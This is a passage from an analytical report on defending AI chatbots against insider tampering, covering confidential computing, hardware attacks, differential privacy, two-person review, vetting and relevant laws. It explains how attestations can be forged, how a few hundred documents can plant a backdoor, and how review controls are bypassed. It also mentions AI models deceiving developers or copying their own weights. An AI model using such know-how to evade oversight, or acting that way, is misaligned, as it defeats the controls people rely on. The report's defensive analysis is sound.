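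| What outsiders can examine | The software itself, within 90 days of its entry in the log | Hashes of the software; Google planned wider inspection in November 2025 | The code, but not the models or system prompts |

Google's design requires the most trust. The phone relies on Google's internal systems to check that Google's servers are genuine, so Google could approve a modified server that copied users' data. Anderson and colleagues, whose firm spent 100 working days reviewing the system for Google, conclude that a rogue administrator should not be able to read anything but that Google "as a whole organization" could. They call this unavoidable because whoever designs the chips can build in a way to extract data. The same argument applies to Apple's own chips, but it does not explain why a user's phone cannot check the software itself, as it can with Apple's and WhatsApp's systems. The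 review did not cover the AMD part of the system.

Meta buys its chips from other companies, so it would need their help, or a flaw in their products, to get around the hardware. But its guarantees depend on AMD and Nvidia technologies that NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed WhatsApp's system, says have "imperfect track records". Apple tries to reduce this dependence in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation for the most sensitive components there relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key should not be enough to fake it. When MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported the move in June, Apple was still phasing in the full protections.

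Outsiders cannot read WhatsApp's private system prompts, which weakens integrity checks. The public log records a hash of each prompt, which commits Meta to a particular version, but a prompt that favoured one brand of medicine would still pass every attestation check. Data also leaves the sealed hardware by design when the assistant needs to search the web, because it sends Meta a readable query of up to 100 characters (Meta, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, 2025). The query carries no user identity and users can turn web search off, but a query such as "divorce lawyer" with the name of a small town may still reveal a good deal about the user.

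Apple and WhatsApp also try to stop attackers from targeting a particular user. Their routing systems cannot identify who sent a request, so they cannot steer one person's requests to a compromised server. Suppose a service has 10,000 servers, an attacker controls one of them, and each request goes to a server at random. Someone who sends 20 requests a day will reach the compromised server about once every 500 days. That makes a bribed insider much less useful to someone who wants to read a particular dissident's chats.

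Such a design can easily fail in its details. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues found before launch, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after it had computed the software's hash. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run code that copied every message, while users' phones still received a valid attestation. In another, an attacker who broke into one sealed server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine.

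Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concludes that the basic design is sound and that other companies have probably made similar mistakes. The audit is good evidence that outside testing works, and a reason to be cautious about any confidential-computing service that has not published an audit.

### Attacks on the hardware

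Researchers have also attacked the chips. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but in current server chips the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who can watch the traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes work out a secret from the pattern.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) fitted a device between a server's memory and its main board, and also controlled the server's operating system. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. From an up-to-date Intel machine they extracted a key that let them forge attestations. With it, they could run unprotected AI software that still passed Nvidia's check for confidential computing. They also extracted secret keys from a protected program on AMD's newest server chips.

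SecurityWeek reported that two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on an older type of memory. Intel (2025) responded that its technology is not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD takes the same position. Neither company can easily repair existing machines, because the weakness is in the encryption hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

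Nearly all outside hackers and most employees of an AI company lack the physical access this attack requires, but a technician in the data centre could have it. The technician would also need control of the server's software, which is another person's job in a well-run company, so the attack would usually take two insiders or one with unusually broad access. Cameras, sealed cases and records of who enters each room therefore help protect users' chats. Apple photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution before sealing them, and fits a switch that detects tampering.

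An attacker could also forge an attestation without entering the company's data centre. They could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to make a fake machine look genuine. A service that trusts any authentic Intel or AMD chip might accept the fake. The company can prevent this by listing the chips it has installed and trusting only those. Meta publishes such a list in an outside log, and Apple keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses.

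*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root secret from EPYC Milan, a line of AMD server chips, using only software and no device in the machine. The chip combines this secret with the version numbers of its internal software to make the key that signs its attestations. Anyone with the secret could presumably sign as a fully updated chip. If a service accepted Milan chips, this would defeat the check for security patches that Meta added after its audit. For insider threats, this attack is more worrying than one that requires tampering with hardware, because a remote administrator may have the access it needs.

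Even so, confidential computing greatly reduces the number of people who can read a chat. An insider such as a support worker or database engineer, who might otherwise need only a login and a pretext, needs either a flaw that the company has not fixed or both specialised skill and access to the right machine.

### What the company can no longer see

A company that cannot read conversations has more trouble finding people who misuse its service. For example, it cannot compare a series of requests to look for signs of a planned cyberattack. Anthropic retains data from its most capable models for this purpose. In WhatsApp's system, classifiers can check a message inside the sealed hardware, but Meta designed it so that the company cannot observe the results or the size of the traffic that might reveal them.

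The model can still refuse a request. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said Incognito Chat would decline or redirect some lines of inquiry, according to Quartz (2026). But a refusal affects only one conversation. The company cannot ban a user it cannot identify, and a person who is refused can rephrase the question.

eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when even its operator cannot see what users ask. The question applies to tampering as well as to misuse. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy of GPT-4o partly by watching early usage. If an insider biased a model that ran in sealed hardware, the company would depend much more on users noticing and complaining, and the bias could last longer. Confidential computing can thus strengthen confidentiality at some cost to integrity.

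The company can avoid part of this drawback by testing the model with invented conversations instead of reading real ones, since everyone uses the same model. Users can also choose to share evidence. On WhatsApp, they can export a report that includes their messages, the model's responses and the attestation of the software that produced them, though this feature is off by default. Tests and reports will catch a visible bias more reliably than they will catch a patient criminal, because criminals have no reason to report themselves.

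Companies could reasonably make different choices for different products. A tool that summarises family messages gives criminals little help, so little is lost if the company cannot read the messages. Making data unreadable is harder to justify for an agent that can write and run code for hours. Such an agent also needs to remember its work, whereas WhatsApp's servers retain nothing, so the phone must resend the earlier conversation with every request.

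### Differential privacy and its limits

These controls protect conversations while a company stores or processes them. If the company trains a model on those conversations, the model may memorise passages and reveal them to strangers. Differential privacy reduces this risk by setting an exact limit on how much any single record can influence the model.

Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private, with settings ε and δ, if for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*:

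Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

When ε is close to zero, training gives nearly the same range of results with or without a given record, so the model can reveal very little about it. The second setting, δ, is a small allowance for cases where the ε limit fails. To meet these limits, the training software caps how far each record can move the model's weights and then adds random noise.

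Google used this method for all of the pre-training of VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the settings as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that has a one-in-a-million chance without a particular sequence in the training data has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance with it.

The researchers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorised passages, although every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. The protection considerably reduced the model's ability.

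| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, without differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 |

Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. The researchers judged VaultGemma roughly equal to ordinary models from five years earlier. General knowledge probably suffered most because many facts appear in only a few documents, and a method that hides the influence of single records also makes rare facts harder for the model to learn. A company that competes on the quality of its answers would find this a large loss to accept for privacy in pre-training.

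Differential privacy might also seem to be a defence against poisoning, since a poisoned document is only another record whose influence it limits. The guarantee weakens very quickly, however, when an attacker adds many records. Suppose that *D*₀ is a clean dataset and *D*ₖ is the same dataset with *k* records changed. Changing them one at a time applies the inequality *k* times, and each step multiplies the limit by e^ε:

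Pr[*M*(*D*ₖ) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^(*k*ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*₀) ∈ *S*] + δ × (e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

If a clean model would show a harmful behaviour with a probability of one in a million, the formula with VaultGemma's settings limits the probability after poisoning as follows.

| Poisoned sequences | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 or more | 100%, which is no limit at all |

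For 250 sequences, the factor e^(*k*ε) is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but those documents would fill at least 410 sequences of VaultGemma's length. To give 250 records together the same ε that VaultGemma gives one, a developer would have to set ε to 0.008 per record, which would require far more noise or data.

Even after the guarantee runs out, the attack might fail, because the caps and the noise might still weaken poisoned examples. The VaultGemma paper does not test this, so a company would have to test it before relying on it.

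The same arithmetic applies to honest users. Someone who mentions an illness in 50 conversations has contributed at least 50 records, and the guarantee for all of them together provides no meaningful protection. A company can instead treat everything one user writes as a single record. This would protect a person's whole history but require more noise for the same amount of data. A poisoner would also have to open 250 accounts instead of writing 250 chats from one.

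## Controls on who can change a model, its data or its instructions

Counting everything a user writes as one record would slow down an outside poisoner, but hardly an employee who can edit the training data directly. To stop that employee, a company has to control how changes reach its users. An engineer who wants a chatbot to favour one brand of medicine could edit the system prompt, slip examples into the post-training data, or train a biased copy of the model and swap it for the real one. Colleagues or software can stop the change at several points on each route.

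### Proposing and approving a change

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way for an insider to change a chatbot's behavior because the prompt is just text. A company can protect it by handling it like program code. An engineer proposes an edit, software shows a colleague which words would change and runs some test conversations, and the edit goes live only after the colleague approves it. This stops one person from rewriting the chatbot's instructions alone, but a harmful edit can still go live if the reviewer agrees with it or an executive has told the reviewer to accept it.

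Review also fails if there is a way round it, as there was at xAI when somebody changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), an American research organisation's guide to protecting models from theft, lists the usual ways. The review software may have a flaw or a feature that forces a change through, or the engineer may be able to reach the files directly. One remedy is to have the serving computers reject any prompt that lacks a digital signature from the review system, so that a prompt edited directly would not be used.

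The two-person rule requires a second person to approve an action. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* compares it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and recommends it for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a company's most advanced models. Under this design, nobody has permanent access to the most critical systems.

A delay between proposing a change and approving it makes the rule stronger. For models that need protection from state-backed hackers, RAND suggests a delay of at least 24 hours for any change to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. The same delay for prompt changes would have given xAI's staff a working day to notice an edit made at 3:15 a.m.

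Separation of duties divides a process among several people. For example, one engineer writes the prompt, another approves it, a release team puts it live and a security team keeps the logs. This stops any one person from both making a harmful change and erasing the evidence, but it does not stop a group working together. Banerjee and Aarne would even separate the teams that build different data filters, so that no insider knows how to get past all of them. They concede that engineers who cannot see the whole system may build worse filters, and that the few people who can see it gain power.

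### How much a second person helps

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 employees would make a harmful change if they could. Requiring two people for every change cuts the chance of a harmful one getting through to 1 in a million (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) only if the two people are independent and the reviewer never misses anything.

Let *p* be the chance that the person proposing a change is malicious, *c* the chance that the reviewer is then malicious too, and *m* the chance that an honest reviewer misses the harm. The chance that a harmful change gets through is:

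*p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*)

| Situation | *c* | *m* | Chance of a harmful change, with *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people, perfect review | 0.001 | 0 | 1 in 1 million |
| One malicious proposer in ten has an accomplice as reviewer, perfect review | 0.1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Independent people, reviewers miss one harmful change in five | 0.001 | 0.2 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Independent people, reviewers approve everything | 0.001 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

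A reviewer who misses one harmful change in five makes the rule about 200 times weaker than the simple multiplication suggests. Repeated attempts weaken it further. If the reviewer treats each harmful edit they catch as an honest mistake and sends it back, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. Reviewers should therefore report suspicious changes as well as reject them.

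Review is weaker if engineers can pick their own reviewers. A company with 5,000 employees would have five malicious ones on average, and if two of them know each other, each can approve any change the other makes. A foreign intelligence service that had recruited both would make sure they knew each other. The company can instead assign reviewers at random, and the US government's security guidance suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, quotes this guidance. It would also require at least one of the two people to come from a small, specially vetted group whenever the action involves the weights.

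AI agents raise the same problem. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy reviews it, the review is not independent, because any backdoor or bias in one copy is also in the other. Having a different company's model review the change would help, as would keeping a human reviewer for changes to prompts, training data and release software. But people who have to approve a lot of machine-written code may stop reading it closely, which raises *m*.

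### Training data and training runs

When an engineer adds a few hundred examples to the post-training data, the change is much harder to spot than a biased prompt, which people can read. It therefore matters more that the company can tell who added what.

Signing a dataset makes later edits detectable. When reviewers approve a dataset, software computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. Before training, the software recomputes the hashes, and changing even one word produces a mismatch. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite and a second approval for any change to a dataset. These measures stop an insider from adding poison after the review, but they don't address poison that was already in the dataset when it was approved.

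A provenance record is a verifiable history of where data came from and who changed it. For a web page, it would include the address and the date of collection. For synthetic data, it should name the model that wrote each example, since a biased model can pass on its bias through harmless-looking text. The record should also list every filter that engineers applied, to help expose poisoning by deletion. It cannot show that a contractor wrote examples honestly, but if investigators later find that the examples were poisoned, they can use it to trace every dataset and model that used them.

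RAND makes a similar point about SLSA, a widely used framework for recording how software was built. SLSA gives some assurance about how source code was turned into a finished program, but it does not show that the source code was free of tampering or that the supplier was honest.

External data needs a further barrier. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all of it in an isolated area until software has screened it, and having people review whatever the software flags. This makes an outsider's work harder, but they accept that even the best available screening does not stop a sophisticated attacker. If 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor, an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents needs to send 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that this would still be only about 0.0003% of a hypothetical model's 100 trillion training tokens.

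An insider could also sabotage the filter. To catch this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples in the incoming data and checking that the filter removes them. This test would expose a filter that was switched off or badly weakened, but it would probably miss one altered to let through a single unusual kind of poisoned data.

Insiders can also interfere with the training run. If a company can reproduce a run exactly, a second team can repeat it with the recorded data, code and settings and compare the resulting weights. A mismatch would reveal a step that somebody left out of the record, such as extra training on a secret dataset. The recorded inputs may themselves include poison, though, and matching weights show only that those inputs produced the model.

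Reproducing a training run exactly is difficult in practice. Banerjee and Aarne note that training normally gives slightly different results each time, even with the same data, so an auditor cannot easily tell tampering from chance. Recording every step in full would also take a lot of storage. One copy of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so 100,000 copies would fill 200,000 terabytes. A company could instead save occasional checkpoints and repeat a random sample of the stretches of training between them. If an insider tampered with one of 1,000 stretches and the auditors repeated 50, they would have a 5% chance of choosing the right one. Even this modest chance of detection might deter an insider who has a career to lose.

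### Swapped weights, staged release and rollback

Once training ends, the weights should stop changing, which makes them much easier to protect. The company computes a hash of the approved checkpoint and signs it, and each serving computer checks the signature before it loads the model. This stops an engineer from replacing the approved model with a biased copy trained at home, unless the engineer can also use the signing key, so the key needs the two-person rule too. A valid signature shows only that nobody has swapped the weights since the company signed them. If someone poisoned the training data, the company could unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

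Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check while the model is running, ideally through a channel built into the hardware, because someone could alter the weights after they are loaded. They admit that nobody has a good equivalent for training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. They would also require several people to authorise each release, with a log of who approved it, what tests it passed and how the company intended the model to behave. In a dispute over a bias, the record of intended behaviour would show whether the bias was company policy or had been introduced secretly.

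Staged release means giving a new version to a small share of users first. On a service with a billion conversations a day, a bias that affects 1 in 100 conversations would affect 30 million in the first three days of a full release. Staff needed roughly that long to understand the first complaints about GPT-4o. Releasing to 1% of users would reduce the number to 300,000. This only works if someone notices the problem during the trial, and GPT-4o's trial users seemed to like the faulty version. Staged release is also almost useless against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

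Restoring an earlier version, or rollback, limits the harm after a company discovers tampering. An old prompt can be restored quickly, but a model takes longer, as it did with GPT-4o, so it helps to keep the last approved model ready to run. Going back one version removes only tampering that arrived with the latest version. If somebody poisoned the data two versions ago, the previous model is poisoned too, and the company needs its provenance records to work out how far back to go.

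The two-person rule can delay an urgent fix to a harmful chatbot when only one engineer is on duty at night. The company can let that engineer restore any version that two people have already approved, but not install a new one. The most harm a malicious engineer could then do is restore an old version with a known flaw.

### Vetting, grievances and departures

All these controls work better if fewer of the people involved are malicious. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of sensitivity for jobs at an AI company, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone would fill in a detailed background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the two highest levels, investigators would also interview applicants and their referees. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest.

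Vetting works best on people whose past contains warning signs. RAND warns that a capable state may train someone to look like an ideal candidate before they apply. The state may also pressure an honest employee after hiring. A recruiter might ask for one small, seemingly harmless favour, such as a copy of a file, and then threaten to expose the employee unless they do more. Thiergart and colleagues say that private companies have limited ability to screen staff and may need government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that US agencies share intelligence about insider threats with AI companies.

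Grievances also deserve attention. US guidance quoted by Thiergart and colleagues refers to "compelling evidence" that repeated disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues often come before some kinds of insider crime. DTEX's *i³ Threat Advisory* describes a typical case at an unnamed company, where an engineer missed a promotion and was then laid off. In their last week, the engineer planted a program designed to delete every user account in the company as soon as the company deleted the engineer's own. The engineer installed it using a password from a confidential security report that a junior colleague had shown them. Nobody had changed the password since.

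Investigators had raised warning signs around the time of the missed promotion, but the company put them down to natural disappointment. It now plans to keep a list of disgruntled employees so that its software can raise alerts about them. This might catch another saboteur, but it could also teach employees to hide their complaints and managers to leave complaints out of their notes. Dealing with a complaint may prevent more harm than watching the person who made it, and a fair hearing takes a company very little effort. Tian, the ByteDance intern, blames his interference partly on an ignored complaint, though former colleagues dispute his account and an ignored complaint would not excuse sabotage.

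When employees leave, the company should remove their access at once. DTEX reports that North Korean IT workers dismissed by a blockchain company tried to get back into its main database and run destructive code, but failed because the company had already cut off their access. In the engineer's case, however, the hidden program was set to run when the account was deleted. DTEX found the program during a routine review of the engineer's last 60 days of activity. A company can reduce this danger by suspending an account and deleting it only after such a review. DTEX sells monitoring software and doesn't identify its clients, so its cases show what can happen but not how often.

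### How well monitoring picks out the right person

Suppose a company monitors 5,000 employees, one of whom is malicious. The monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, which sounds accurate. It will flag:

0.01 × 4,999 ≈ 50 innocent people

If the check also has a 90% chance of flagging the malicious employee, a person it flags has less than a 2% chance of being that employee. If the check runs every month and each month's errors are independent, about 11% of the innocent staff, or nearly 570 people, will be flagged at least once in a year.

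Monitoring is still useful despite these numbers, because investigators can examine 50 people much more closely than 5,000. Suppose a second, independent check wrongly flags 5% of innocent people and, like the first, catches the malicious one 90% of the time. It would leave two or three innocent people under suspicion, with an 81% chance that the culprit is also still on the list. But a company that suspends or dismisses people after the first flag will nearly always punish someone innocent.

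Limiting access reduces opportunities for harm, and it also reduces false accusations because fewer people need to be monitored. If only 100 employees can change the weights or the post-training data, a check on that group will wrongly flag about one of them.

RAND cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. This is a good reason to train staff to report what they see, but the figure also implies that in most cases nobody noticed anything. It also leaves out innocent people who behave the same way. If 5% of the 5,000 employees seemed troubled or resentful in a given year, managers would have 250 people to worry about, and the malicious employee would probably not be among them.

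Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has studied insider cases for many years, and RAND recommends its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* to AI companies. Such case research can show what known offenders had in common and which weaknesses they used. It is weaker evidence about which controls work, because it usually doesn't compare companies that used a control with similar companies that didn't, and because the most careful offenders never appear in it. RAND also considers it unclear how well integrity tests for employees predict misconduct, though some of the tests seem to deter it.

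### Trust, research speed and nationality

Many researchers would dislike working under such controls, and their objections have some merit. Close surveillance may create resentment among staff, which it is supposed to detect. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of the measures they recommend slow people down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures most harmful to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that a company must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

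Researchers need less monitoring if they can experiment on a model through a limited interface but cannot alter the released version. Thiergart and colleagues would ban free experimentation only in the sealed area that holds the weights, and allow it elsewhere on the company's internal network. The two-person rule also protects honest employees. If nobody can change the model alone, colleagues have less reason to suspect any one person when something goes wrong, and a blackmailer has less to gain from threatening an employee. Monitoring emails and personnel records is harder to justify. The US guidance acknowledges that using personnel records could raise serious privacy concerns and calls for lawyers to be involved.

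Vetting can also turn into discrimination by nationality. The US guidance that Thiergart and colleagues quote lists citizenship and nationality among the possible criteria for screening outside developers. Nationality is a crude measure of insider risk, though supporters can reply that foreign governments do recruit or threaten people with family in their territory, and that a company would be foolish to ignore this.

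Suppose that 500 of 5,000 employees come from a country whose intelligence service is trying to recruit them, and that 1 in 1,000 of those 500 is malicious, ten times the rate among the other employees. On average, the 500 include 0.5 malicious people and the other 4,500 include 0.45. Excluding the 500 would turn away more than 499 innocent people and leave nearly half of the risk. Excluding people by country of origin would also have missed Robert Hanssen and the British intelligence officer Kim Philby, who betrayed their own countries.

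A fairer approach is to ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about debts, foreign contacts and relatives whom someone could threaten. Thiergart and colleagues would require people in the middle level and above to report foreign contacts, whatever their nationality. Even neutral questions will weigh more heavily on immigrants, who have more foreign contacts. The company can reduce this unfairness by giving reasons for its decisions, allowing appeals and protecting employees under threat instead of treating them as suspects.

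### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 guide sorts these measures into five levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below it. Many AI companies and researchers now use its terms.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training, and no more access than a job needs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Further training and drills, but the level does not aim to stop insiders |
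| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all staff, screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and two approvals for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A 24-hour delay on changes to the code that controls access to the weights, logs that nobody can edit, and vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters the place that holds the weights |

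RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. A company that announces it has reached SL2 has therefore promised little protection against its own staff. At SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights, and giving outside testers an employee's login to see how much damage they could do. At SL4, staff should know how to report a senior official to somebody outside the company, such as the FBI. In 2024, RAND thought no company could yet reach SL5.

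RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights. RAND says that protecting a model's integrity is also important but leaves it out of the guide. Many of the same controls help against both theft and tampering, including the two-person rule and regular comparison of running software with an approved copy. Others help much less against tampering. For example, RAND suggests that researchers who need flexible access should use a connection that limits each of them to 1 gigabyte of outgoing data a month. That makes it very slow to steal a model of 1,000 gigabytes or more. But the limit doesn't apply to incoming data, and the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in experiments would fill only about 2 megabytes.

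RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its earlier approach to the methods and know-how behind AI models, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. It proposes five levels of protection, again focused on confidentiality. Work on SL5 has become broader. Thiergart and colleagues include poisoning and backdoors among the threats, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's original guide, proposes a national programme against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

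### What the companies say they do

In October 2024 Anthropic published plans, which it called non-binding, to give employees only temporary access to its models' weights. Each request would need a reason and another employee's approval. The company also planned to require code review, keep provenance records for software and set out fake weights as bait for thieves. It later listed two-party authorisation and formal change management among the measures it had introduced for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It said the measures were meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers.

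That aim did not cover all insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusions in a footnote to its safety policy, according to the policy history it publishes (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this security standard. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it excluded the people best able to plant a hidden behaviour without leaving traces. A company can reasonably state what its standard doesn't cover, since a promise to stop every skilled insider would not be credible. But meeting such a standard doesn't assure users that the company can stop one.

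Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July describes a plan to log all of the company's critical AI development and have AI analyse the logs for signs of tampering. The analysis would look for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders, and for training data that conflicts with the published principles for the company's models. This would address slow, deliberate changes that a busy human reviewer might miss. It would also depend heavily on the model that analyses the logs, which might share a flaw with the AI insiders it is supposed to watch.

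For models that can automate AI research, the policy also recommends that companies across the industry guard against unauthorised changes to the models and restrict even their chief executive's ability to get round internal rules on using them. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, so the limit on chief executives is an aspiration.

For now, reporting channels are probably the more practical check on executives. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose who receives the report, but if it concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also says it will not use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But the policy is about catastrophic risks, so an employee who discovered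 that somebody had biased the chatbot towards a brand of medicine might not be sure whether to use this channel.

xAI's promise to enforce review of employees' changes to Grok's prompt, which VentureBeat reported, is narrower. It addresses tampering directly, but it does not cover training data or weights, and it would not restrain an owner who could order the reviewers to agree.

OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard. The draft would give these companies common rules on poisoning, backdoors and staff access. The contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, and their help does not mean that their companies have adopted it. The draft also treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include controls designed specifically for them.

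Anthropic now names sabotage and manipulation of its models alongside theft in its published safety goals. Progress against theft is easier to demonstrate, because a company can count the people who can copy the weights and measure how fast data can leave the building. A comparable measure for tampering would be the number of people who can change a prompt, a training dataset or a released model without anyone else's approval. The company could test that number by asking trusted staff to attempt harmless unauthorised changes and recording how many of those changes reach users.

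## Laws, disclosure and outside checks

A company that tested its staff in this way could keep a bad result secret. The executives whom the result would embarrass usually decide whether to publish it, and they may also set the testing team's budget. A company's own controls are therefore weakest at restraining its leaders, who can often overrule or replace the people doing the checking, and at disclosing bad news, which nobody inside has much reason to spread.

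Outsiders can make up for some of the weaknesses in a company's own safeguards. Legislators can require security measures and incident reports, and can protect employees who report problems. Regulators can demand records, and independent reviewers can examine a company's systems if they have access.

### European rules on poisoning, insiders and data breaches

The EU's AI Act is the only law covered here that mentions poisoning. Article 15 requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and "model poisoning", which in the Act means tampering with ready-made components used in training. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loans. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, though a bank that built a loan-assessment tool on the same model would have to comply. The Act set August 2026 as the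 starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for systems of this kind.

The models behind the biggest chatbots come under Article 55 instead. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. An explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* extends this to the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate, which would include training. Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce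 them, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

"Adequate" is a vague standard, so the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on security. Its definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by people or AI models with access to sensitive resources, and its first example is senior management. Accidents count only if they leak a model, so the definition would not cover an engineer who left a safety filter off by mistake.

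Companies that sign the code commit themselves to:

- state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders
- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights
- train staff to recognise and report insider threats
- isolate models so that they cannot copy their own weights elsewhere
- check training data for signs of tampering.

A company may replace any of the listed measures with another that achieves the same objective. Under the code, a board committee or similar body should also oversee the risks, and at least one executive who does not run research or products should monitor them. This gives someone senior a reason to object to a colleague's order, although a chief executive who controls the board could still appoint someone compliant.

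The security commitments do not apply to a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption makes much more sense for theft than for tampering. A thief would gain little from such a model, but an insider could still do great harm by biasing it if many people use it.

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is the most important European law covering users' conversations. A company that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify a data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people concerned is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. A supplier that processes data for another company must alert that company to any breach. A company that fails to report a breach can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November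 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, which both laws define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

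These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", in the words of the Californian law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but each company decides how much to promise. A company that excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard, as Anthropic has in its safety policy, would have less to comply with.

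Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in almost the same words. It can be any of the following:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
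3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

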